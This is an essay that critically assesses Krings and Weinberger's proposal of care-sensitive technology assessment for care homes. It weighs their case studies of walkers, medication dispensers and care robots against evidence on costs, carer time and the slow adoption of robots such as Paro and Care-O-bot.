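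They take the idea of "tinkering" from the philosopher Annemarie Mol. In Mol's view, technology such as a thermometer can be part of good care, but whether a device works depends on people continually adapting it to the situation and the situation to it. A carer might lower a handle, move a chair out of the way, or put a device aside on a bad day. The work never ends, because the patient's health and the routine of the home keep changing.

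Technology assessment researchers have long dealt with precaution, sustainability and public participation. Krings and Weinberger regard these as forms of care but think addressing them is not enough. They argue that developers of care technology still follow a "technology-first" logic and often overlook old age, frailty, forgetfulness, anxiety and personal preferences. They cite four studies as evidence: MOVEMENZ, QuartrBack, a 2014 study of technology and networks in home care, and JuBot, which runs from 2021 to 2026.

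Their cases show several kinds of mismatch. Some residents forgot their walkers and held on to handrails, chairs or material carts instead. Others found walkers inconvenient because they could not park them beside the dining area. Automatic medication dispensers did not fit residents' daily rhythms. A humanoid robot had trouble with a threshold in the dining area and a pillar in the common room.

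Carers and volunteers could imagine technology that would help residents move about, but they immediately pointed out that somebody would have to charge the batteries, install updates, fix faults, and manage and protect the data. They did not see where the time would come from. This objection is serious because developers often promote such devices as a way to give carers more time for patients.

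Krings and Weinberger therefore propose "care-sensitive TA", in which researchers, developers, carers and people in care would assess and develop technology together, within everyday care. Devices would support care and be changed in response to experience in care. Evaluation and tinkering would continue after a device was introduced. In the long run, they want the idea of care to extend beyond human beings, but they do not explain what this would mean for a care home.

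JuBot's contribution is hard to isolate because no finding is attributed to it by name. The humanoid robot was probably JuBot's, since MOVEMENZ started without a device and QuartrBack developed a tracker. If so, JuBot shows that a building's layout could still stop a robot in the 2020s.

### How far the cases support the argument

The cases show that devices can fail for reasons a laboratory test would miss, but not how common such failures are. The article contains no counts of users, homes or failures. Krings and Weinberger chose the examples to illustrate their point and mention no device that worked well.

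It is also unclear whether technology-first development caused them. People with dementia forget even familiar and useful things, so a forgotten walker does not prove that its designers ignored old people. A robot that cannot cross a threshold may need better wheels, or the home may need a ramp. By Mol's standard, the residents who reached for a handrail or a cart were arguably tinkering successfully.

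Low sales also do not settle whether care robots are useful, because a useful robot could fail for other reasons. Weinberger and Decker list several reasons why assistive technology has not spread, including high costs, doubts about whether it works, legal uncertainty and a lack of training for carers. At the 2019 event, the robotics engineer Birgit Graf said that care homes usually cannot pay for practical trials themselves.

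TAB is more hopeful about robots than Krings is. It reports that many people see great potential in autonomous service robots to relieve staff and support people in everyday life. It also says that nobody knows whether or when robots will be common in care, and it wants politicians to ensure that care providers do not systematically use automation to cut staff. Krings does not reject robots, and in 2019 she saw an important role for innovative technology in shaping the future of care. The main difference is that she wants people to decide what good care is before they choose the technology.

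The figures for actual use are a reason for caution. Fifteen German care homes were trying out Paro in early 2012, and Kehl put the number using it at around 50 in 2018, very few for a country where 709,000 people already lived in care homes in 2007. Care-O-bot, which German engineers had been developing since the 1990s largely for home care, had been used to guide customers around electronics shops. Graf told the Bundestag event that robots able to provide complex physical care were still at the research stage. These figures predate the recent advances in AI, which may have made robots better at navigating and talking to people. Care homes would still need money to buy robots and staff time to maintain them.

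Care-sensitive TA has a similar problem with time. Krings and Weinberger concede in a footnote that local solutions have limits and may not transfer. If every home has to keep adapting a device to its own rooms and residents, the work would probably fall to the carers, who have already said they have no time to charge the batteries. Krings and Weinberger do not say in the article who would pay for the extra hours, or how a manufacturer could sell a product that each home has to keep changing.

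Kehl raises a deeper difficulty for any approach based on needs, which is that a survey can establish what people want but not what a society ought to provide. If developers treat needs as whatever customers will pay for, starting from needs becomes ordinary market research. Krings's call for a public debate about good care is a reasonable response, and she can draw a standard for that debate from the ethics of care. But that standard does not settle whether a care home with a fixed budget should buy a robot or hire another carer. To answer that, researchers would have to compare the two in similar homes, recording how residents fare and how staff spend their time, much as Krings recommended in 2019.
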